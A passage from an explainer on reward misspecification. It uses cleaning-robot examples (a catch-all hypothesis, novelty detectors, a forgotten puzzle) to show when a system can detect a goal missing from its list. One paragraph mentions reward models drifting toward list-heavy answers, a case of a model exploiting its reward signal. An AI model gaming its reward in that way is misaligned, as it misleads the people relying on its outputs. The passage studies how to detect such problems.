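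A *catch-all hypothesis* adds "none of these" to the list of goals. Suppose the cleaning robot gives it a probability of 10%, and the owner then orders the careful plan. If one of the named goals were right, the owner would have only a 1% chance of ordering that plan, by mistake. Under the catch-all, all three plans are equally likely, so the chance is one in three. By Bayes' rule, the catch-all's probability rises to 79%, which gives the robot a good reason to ask what it is missing.

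Before the owner speaks, though, the catch-all is of little use. It implies no plan, so it can't conflict with the other candidates, and its probability is 10% whether or not there is a puzzle on the floor. If the robot defers at 10%, it will ask about every room, and if its threshold is higher, it will ruin the puzzle without asking.

The designer must also decide how likely each observation would be if none of the named goals were right. Bobu and colleagues' method does this by treating an unexplained push as random variation around the robot's current plan. If the designer makes this variation far too wide or too narrow, the robot treats every push as explained and never detects a missing goal. The researchers set the width using pushes whose purpose they already knew.

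Checking how well the candidates fit a person's behavior has the same limit, since it needs behavior to check. It works best when people can correct the system before it does anything irreversible, and do so in varied situations. Milli and colleagues' ten rounds of obedience are one way to collect such evidence in advance, but they would help the cleaning robot only if a fragile object was in the way during at least some of those rounds.

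### Unfamiliar situations and unlisted values

The designer forgot something in both the lava and puzzle examples, but a novelty detector could flag only the lava, which is unfamiliar to the robot. The puzzle may have been on the floor all week, and the more often the robot had seen it, the less novel the detector would rate it.

| Situation | Familiar? | Can a candidate express what matters? | What could reveal the problem |
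|---|---|---|---|
| Time against dust in an ordinary room | Yes | Yes | Disagreement between candidates |
| Lava, with raw measurements | No | Yes | Disagreement or a novelty detector |
| Lava, after a three-terrain classifier | No | Often not | A novelty detector that uses the raw measurements |
| A puzzle that has been there all week | Yes | No | An order, correction or complaint |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test a novelty detector, but their results suggest that one would have to examine the measurements before the classifier does. Once the classifier has labeled a lava cell as a target, there may be nothing unusual left to detect.

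With reward models, familiar answers can form an unfamiliar pattern. About 8% of the answers in the comparisons were lists, so a single list is nothing new, but a batch in which half the answers are lists is very unusual. Comparing whole batches with the original data would catch a change that a test of each answer could miss. But someone has to choose what to count, and Eisenstein and colleagues found their five errors by inspecting the outputs. A blanket penalty on unfamiliar answers would also discourage answers that are new because they are better.

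When the situation is familiar but a value is missing from the list, the evidence has to come from people, and it helps to collect it under varied circumstances. In Bobu and colleagues' experiment, the person's body was present in every demonstration, and whether the robot mistook concern for the body for concern for the laptop depended on the path. An operator could ask for demonstrations from several starting positions, or move the laptop between demonstrations, so that protecting the laptop no longer explains them all.
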